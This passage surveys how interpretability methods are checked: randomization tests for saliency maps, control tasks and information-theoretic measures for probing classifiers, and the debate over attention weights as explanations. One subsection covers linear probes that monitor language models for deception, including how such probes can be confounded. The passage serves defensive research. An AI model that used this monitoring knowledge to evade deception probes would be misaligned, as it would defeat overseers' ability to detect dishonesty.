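Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. In the first, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, and covered the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. If a map correctly marks the regions the network uses, the class score should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much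 better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the ranking was roughly reversed on the second test, randomization.

Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. For a patch of map A and the same patch of map B, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero and only C remains in the numerator. With pixel values from 0 to 1, C is usually 0.0009, so two noise patches with a variance of 0.05 each give 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. This is close to the best possible score, although noise explains nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which gives the gradient method an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

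A saliency map can also change because the randomized network adds noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the error in using a map's scores to predict how the output responds to a change in the image. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, the average over ten images was 2.8 for the trained network. It rose to about 1,200 when the output layer and the block below it were random, and to 12.7 million when the next block down was also random. They suggest that randomization makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients more erratic.

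Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing a network's upper layers leaves the trained lower layers in place. If the network is written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random layers above, then g cannot respond to a pixel that φ does not respond to. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. In VGG-16, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were unimportant both before and after the weights above layer 12 were randomized.

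Strong activations also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues compare a group of strong activations with a group of weak ones, each strong activation being at least K times as large as any weak one. Both groups feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π,

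where γ is the square root of the number of weak activations divided by the number of strong ones. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With a hundred times as many weak activations it rises to 25%, so the protection is not absolute.

Randomizing a single layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, contain skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the originals. If the output barely changes, a faithful explanation of it should also change very little.

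Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation ought to respond when the model's behaviour changes. They conclude that the test can only show whether randomization has an effect, and that nobody should use its scores to rank the methods that pass. This is a sound objection to ranking, but it does not vindicate Guided Backpropagation. When Sixt and colleagues produced maps for two different classes, they left all the trained weights in place, so half-random networks can't explain why so many of the maps came out the same. A method can also do well on the blurring test while ignoring the class, because in a photograph with one main object, a map that marks the most strongly textured region will often cover what the network needs.

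A later defence, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), reinterprets the maps as representing the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. This interpretation fits the finding that trained convolutional layers remove irrelevant background, but it abandons the original aim of showing how much each pixel counted towards a chosen class.

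### Smooth and Efficient tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth test makes N slightly noisy copies of the image and averages their saliency maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. The averaging removes much of the noise that had favoured gradients. The test also randomizes the network from the bottom layer up, which destroys the strong early-layer activations first. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50 because larger values changed the results little.

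With 50 copies, the gradient methods looked worse because their maps before and after randomization were more alike than the original test had suggested. Guided Backpropagation's result hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise accounts for some of the gap that Adebayo and colleagues found, but most of it remained.

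The Efficient test drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and highest when they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained.

For example, a map with 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of three others has an entropy of 0.94. If the random network's scores spread evenly over the four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the result is 0.47. The idea is that a network that has learned nothing should have a less orderly explanation.

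The rankings changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. No method was best on every task. Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues say all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test. This agrees with the 2020 correction, because full randomization includes the lower layers.

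But the Efficient test has its own weakness, because a histogram ignores where the scores are. Scrambling all the pixels of a map leaves the result unchanged, and so would moving the highlighted patch from a cat to a dog in the same image. A map could also pass because its brightness values had spread out, even if it kept the outline of the object. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, partly addresses this weakness by adding a second test that compares the maps for two classes.

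Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests themselves were reliable. A reliable test's results should stay stable when the images or weights are disturbed slightly and change when they are disturbed severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The revised tests usually scored higher than the original, though not always by a statistically significant margin. In some settings, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below maps of pure noise.

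### Methods that pass and still do no better than guessing

A saliency map may depend on the model's weights and still mislead its reader. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether users can infer from a feature's score how the model would behave if that feature changed. For example, a user might want to know whether raising an applicant's income raises the predicted chance of a loan, or whether the output depends on a watermark on an X-ray.

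Their main theorem covers methods that are linear and have the completeness property described above. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that borrows from game theory.

The problem appears even with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 with slope 2 until x = 0.75, then falls with slope −2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1, the difference, for both. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature separately.

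The theorem generalizes this. Take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for guessing the behaviour from the scores. Let r be the rule's worst-case probability of recognizing a rising model and s the same for a falling one. Then

r + s ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves r = s = 1/2. The proof needs a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to bend between the two. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

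This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than model B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues first consider the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. The gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried, including the gradient, performed close to chance.

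The gradient had passed the 2018 test, and Integrated Gradients passes it when the signs are kept. The image experiment is hard because it treats single pixels as features, while people usually read a map by regions. It still rules out the most literal reading of a map, that changing a bright pixel would alter the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is correct about this for sufficiently small changes, but users often care about larger ones.

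*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem relies on models with many bends, but it also proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what the question is, changing the feature, and running the model many times.

### What a pass and a fail license

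*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. If a saliency method passes, a researcher may conclude that its maps depend on the weights that the test randomized. How much the maps change does not show which of two passing methods is better. A researcher who uses a map to decide whether a network relies on a watermark needs separate evidence, such as the effect of removing the watermark.

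The meaning of a failed test depends on which weights were randomized. If a map barely changes when every layer is randomized, it is not evidence of anything the network learned. If it barely changes when only the higher layers are randomized, but does change when the lower ones are too, it may still show what the lower layers respond to, but it can't explain the choice of class. Both conclusions require checking that randomization changed the network's output, that the maps don't look similar just because they share zeros or omit signs, and that the task should make the trained and randomized networks respond to different parts of the input.

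Guided Backpropagation still fails in this second, limited sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy published in July 2026, continues to list it as the example of a sanity-check failure and attributes the failure to the method's modified backward rule.

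## Probing classifiers: random encoders and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a network without changing its weights, records a layer's activations, and fits the probe to predict the labels from them. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. A linear probe turns the activation vector h into one score per label, Ah + b, and picks the label with the highest score. A multilayer probe first passes h through one or more layers of ReLU units.

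Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls probing a prominent way to analyse language models. High accuracy shows only that a particular probe can recover the label from a particular set of activations, though researchers usually took it to mean that the network encodes the property, and often that the network uses it. The information may have been in the activations before training, and the network may never use it.

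### Untrained encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, probed sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. They used ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and included encoders with random weights. One architecture, BiLSTM-max, reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each activation. Without training, it identified the tense of the main verb with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% after training on English–French translation. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the figures were 85.8% and 90.3%. Training the same encoder to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered its accuracy on all ten tasks, although it gave the best results on practical applications.

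The untrained encoders still received pretrained word vectors, which explains much of their probing accuracy. Grammatical information is also often repeated within a sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb had the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. Averaging the word vectors, with no encoder, gave 89.1% accuracy on the tense task.

On another task, detecting whether someone had replaced a word in the sentence with an unsuitable one, the untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3%. Word vectors can't explain this result, because averaged vectors scored 54.2%, near chance. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself must suit sentences. That now looks doubtful, because six of the seven trained versions also scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, so training had almost no effect. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) later reported that a random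 LSTM scored 49.7% on the same task. It also warns that padding, the filler that brings sentences to equal length, can accidentally favour some methods. Such a detail might account for the 73%.

Wieting and Kiela gave pretrained word vectors to several kinds of random encoder and trained only a simple classifier on top. Over ten practical tasks, the best random encoder came within an average of 1.7 points of InferSent, a trained encoder that requires a lot of annotated data. The same random encoder beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by 0.4 points, though SkipThought used older word vectors.

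Part of the random encoders' success came from their size. One encoder only multiplied each word vector by a random matrix, which expanded it from 300 numbers to 4,096, and then pooled the results. This raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8% on a task of sorting questions by type. A random baseline should therefore have as many dimensions as the encoder it is compared with. The trained encoders still did better where word order matters. SkipThought detected swapped neighbouring words 69.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the best random encoder.

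Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a stricter baseline, an LSTM whose word vectors were also random, and varied the amount of labelled data for the probe. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 detailed labels describing how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives percentage accuracies for the better layer of a bidirectional language model and of the untrained LSTM. The last column is the accuracy from always choosing a word's most frequent tag.

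| Task | Probe training data | Trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, a trained network is only 3 points more accurate than an untrained one at part-of-speech tagging, although it makes half as many errors. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than guessing the most frequent tag. The ranking of networks can also depend on the amount of data. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, did worse than the untrained LSTM with all the data but better with 1%.

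Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of training data memorizes which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any trained one. As with the random BERT, the activations carry the identities of the words, and the probe learns the tags from its labels.

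### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned at the start, in which every word type keeps one random label. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew the labels from the 45 real tags, with the same frequencies. Since the labels are arbitrary, the network can't have learned them, and the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

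selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A small example shows how a flexible probe memorizes. Suppose a network has two activations and represents four words as follows:

- cat: (1, 1)
- cats: (1, −1)
- runs: (−1, 1)
- run: (−1, −1)

The real task is to separate nouns from verbs. A linear probe can do this perfectly by checking whether the first number is positive. Suppose the control task happens to assign label A to "cat" and "run" and label B to "cats" and "runs". Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so any linear score has the same average over each pair and can't be positive for both A words and negative for both B words. The best linear probe gets three of the four words right.

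A probe with two ReLU units can compute

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1,

which is 1 for "cat" and "run" and −1 for the other two. Its control accuracy is 100% and its selectivity is 0, while the linear probe's selectivity is 25 points. Both have perfect accuracy on nouns and verbs. The memorized labels also work in new sentences, because the same words come up again.

Linear probes can memorize too. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with d inputs can fit about half of all random two-way labellings of 2(d + 1) points, and almost none if there are many more points. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, whose vectors have 1,024 entries. For vectors of that size, the limit is roughly 2,050 words. That is far fewer than the vocabulary, but common words make up most of any text, so a probe that memorized their labels could still label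 most of the text correctly.

Their part-of-speech results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its accuracy on real tags, so most of that capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

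Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical links, where the task is to find the word each word depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word, and kept that assignment in every sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the arbitrary ones.

High control accuracy shows that a probe could have memorized the real task, not that it did. Selectivity is more informative when the same probe runs on different activations. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. The trained layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer,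 and that the probe must therefore be using something else that the network learned.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

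where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's average log loss is never below H(T | R) in expectation, so a better probe gives a tighter estimate. On this view, it makes no difference whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks themselves. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. The optimal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since people memorize words when they learn a language.

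Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentences do, provided no two sentences produce the same activations. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language rather than the network. The same holds for a network with random weights, as long as it also keeps sentences distinct. Mutual information therefore can't pass a randomization test, because it is the same before and after training. Training can still change how easily a probe extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers should find a rigorous measure of that ease.

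The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. About 0.39 bits remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of eleven languages BERT did slightly worse than fastText, which would be impossible with perfect probes and shows how much the estimates depend on limited training data. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%.

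Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 binary labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit. The sender transmits the first 100 labels this way, and both sides then train the same probe on them. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct label, every remaining label takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels to perform this well, the total is about 576 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

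Voita and Titov call this an online code. They retrain the probe at ten points as the data grow:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations),

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on everything sent so far. The measure rewards probes that learn from few examples, which is where Zhang and Bowman had found the difference between trained and untrained networks. Another version of the code charges directly for the complexity of the probe's weights, and the two gave similar results.

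For ELMo's word vectors, which sit below the LSTM layers, a large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But the real tags had a shorter code length, 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags. Accuracy was higher on the random tags at eight of the ten probe sizes, while the code was shorter for the real tags at all ten.

Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Across seven tasks, the trained network had the shorter code in every comparison but one. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one of the two codes for ELMo's second layer was slightly shorter with the random network.

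Other papers questioned whether a single number is enough to evaluate a probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that a probe can score well on either accuracy or simplicity alone without being informative, and recommends reporting the trade-off between them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from prompts scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments contradicted that ranking. The paper therefore disputes the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe.

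### Information the network does not use

Better measures of extraction still do not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made tense useless for this task by keeping only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense.

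Probes detected tense even when the network was trained only on past-tense pairs. A BiLSTM trained this way gave a probe accuracy of 82.8%, and the same network trained on an equal number of mixed pairs gave 82.9%. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it could not have succeeded by memorizing the labels of individual verbs. Most of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting with random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

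A more direct approach is to remove the property and see how the network's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations and projected away the directions it used. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because deleting any part of a vector can do damage, whatever that part encodes.

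BERT's original word accuracy was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions, which is out of 768, are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
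| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations damaged its word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depend on that information. Probes easily detected where phrases start (guessing would give 59% accuracy), but removing this information did not harm the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions whichever directions they are.

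Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's word predictions. With only six properties, the test could easily have missed a correlation. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this experiment. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by about 1 point. BERT may also use such information in earlier layers, which this intervention does not change.

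### Probes for deception

Researchers now train linear probes to detect whether a language model is being deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the default training data pair each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to separate the model's activations under the two instructions. The paper then tests probes on ten other datasets, in which the model writes its own responses to scenarios involving deception.

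The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues from 2025 in which such probes reached 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. These results are good evidence that the probes generalize beyond their training sentences, but they don't show what the probes detect. The two instructions use different words, and a probe could respond to traces of them. On the test data, the conversation itself may also reveal the deception. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier would show how much the activations add, and comparing it with a probe on a randomly initialized network would show how much of its score comes from the words alone. It is unclear how often researchers run either comparison on deception probes.

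The word "control" can mean something else in this work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the 2025 probe on the language model Llama 3.3 70B and uses 1,000 "control samples", which are ordinary examples, to set the alarm threshold so that the probe raises few false alarms. These samples don't measure what the probe could have memorized.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses random labels to test probes that sort the evidence a model has retrieved into three categories. With real labels, accuracy on 13 models ranged from 69% to 91%. With shuffled labels it averaged 33.2%, which is chance. The paper concludes that its probes depend on meaningful labels rather than separating arbitrary classes. This test is much easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word keeps its random label, so a probe can memorize the labels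 and reuse them. Shuffling labels across examples leaves no rule that carries over to new examples, so even a probe with unlimited capacity should score at chance on them, and probes on an untrained network would also pass the test.

Random labels also can't reveal that a probe has learned the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines probes trained only on examples in which the model complies with its instructions and the prescribed answer is always the true one. Labeling these examples by truth or by prescribed answer gives the same labels, and therefore the same probe. When the instructions call for deception, the prescribed answer to a two-way question is the false one, so the two sets of labels are opposite and the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer scores 0.1 for the truth, which could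 look as if the model no longer represented the truth. The paper's remedy is to change the training examples so that the true and prescribed answers sometimes differ.

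## Attention weights as explanations

Researchers apply saliency methods and probes to a network from outside, whereas attention weights are numbers that the network computes for its own use. In a text classifier with attention, an encoder first turns the T words of a text into vectors h₁ to h_T. The attention layer gives each vector a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α₁ to α_T that add up to 1. The classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average

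h_α = α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T.

Researchers often displayed attention weights as heatmaps over the text and read them as explanations of the model's output. For example, if "waste" has a weight of 0.6 in a film review that the model classifies as negative, the natural conclusion is that the model did so mainly because of that word.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested it on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, in which the vector at each position can carry information from any other word. They compared this with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

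If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and class. It was 0.37 for film reviews, so the rankings agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings. For the simple encoder, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

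Most words in a long text are irrelevant to the prediction, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and word deletion. Those two measures generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a model's attention weights changed its output. For each text, they kept the encoder's vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste"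 and the new ones emphasized "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no word in common. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. The clearest exception was the discharge summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in these summaries strongly indicate diabetes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

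Such alternatives are easy to find because a two-way classifier reduces the whole text to a single number, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. If the output layer has weights θ, each position has a score sₜ = θ·hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the attention-weighted average of these scores. If three positions have scores of −6, −4 and −2, putting all the attention on the second gives an average of −4, and so does putting half on the first and half on the third. Both give a 1.8% probability that the review is positive, yet the two heatmaps highlight no word in common. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so 178 weights can be adjusted while preserving one number. If the encoder has spread the information behind the prediction across the whole text, so that every score is close to −4, any set of attention weights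 gives nearly the same prediction.

### Removing the most heavily weighted positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. This removes a position's vector but leaves the word in the text, so the other vectors can still carry information about it. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

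Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases the decision stayed the same. This was true even in models that spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. They then removed weights from highest to lowest until the decision changed, and repeated this with other orderings. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually required fewer removals than ordering by attention. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, it did so for more than half of the test texts.

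The results depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, which read the whole text, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the positions had been removed. It changed sooner with encoders that combined only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the positions about as well as gradients or better, which fits the correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder. An attention weight applies to a position, so a heatmap is a poor guide to the importance of words when the vector at each position contains information about the whole text.

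### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but disputed the evidence from altered weights. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same BiLSTM classifier with every attention weight fixed at 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Without learned attention, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The largest drop was from 0.775 to 0.706, on the diabetes task.

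Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two easiest tasks as tests of attention because shuffling the weights could hardly have changed the predictions. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it does not justify using attention heatmaps on such tasks, because a user who sees one cannot tell that the classifier would do equally well without learned attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences. They varied a great deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. The comparison gives a baseline for judging whether two sets of weights are very different, but it doesn't show that any of the eight heatmaps is faithful to its own model.

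Their third test gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources. The weights in the last row come from an adversarial model described below.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
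|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. Similarly, a probe can find information that a network never uses.

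Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. Their search treated every text separately, and no actual model might produce the weights it found. A fairer adversary would be one trained model that attends differently on every text. They trained such a model to minimize

(distance between the two models' predictions) − λ × (distance between their attention weights),

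where a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and an F1 score within 0.01 of the original model's. For full film reviews, the divergence could rise to 0.615 with F1 still at 0.905. For diabetes, a similar divergence lowered F1 to 0.690. Working text by text had therefore exaggerated how freely the weights can change, but models with similar predictions and very different attention do exist.

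The simple model mostly performed poorly with the adversaries' weights. On full film reviews its F1 was 0.700, well below its score with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights learned in ordinary training capture something meaningful that an adversary can't easily replace. A less reassuring explanation is that an adversarial BiLSTM can store its prediction at an uninformative word and attend to that position, where a word-by-word model finds nothing useful. Its heatmap would then mislead anyone who took it to show which words mattered, and they couldn't detect the problem from its accuracy.

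Most of this evidence comes from binary classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tested the trained adversary on question answering and sentence-pair inference, where it did not produce different attention weights. Those tasks may constrain the attention weights, or the training method may have failed.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

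Wiegreffe and Pinter argued more generally that attention provides one explanation among possibly several, so finding another does not make the first false. Serrano and Smith mention a supporting case, in which a question about sports contains several sentences that each identify the topic. A heatmap that highlights one of them is not wrong just because another would have been enough.

Jain and Wallace partly anticipated this. They thought a model should highlight all plausible explanations when there are several, but accepted that someone might settle for one that is sufficient. They also acknowledged that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

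Whether an alternative heatmap undermines an attention explanation depends on what the explanation claims. An alternative that gives the same output counts against the claim that the model gave its answer because it attended to "waste" rather than "was", but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a highlighted passage was enough for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement for the stricter claim, and that their own adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation more cautious. They thought explanations that only need to be plausible should be tested by human judgement, which neither paper used.

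Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. But the BiLSTM's vector at "was" may contain the information that "waste" appears later in the text, so both sets of attention weights could draw on the same word. If so, the example fails because it treats the weight on a position as a weight on the word at that position, a problem that has little to do with whether explanations are unique.

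### How the case differs from a randomization test

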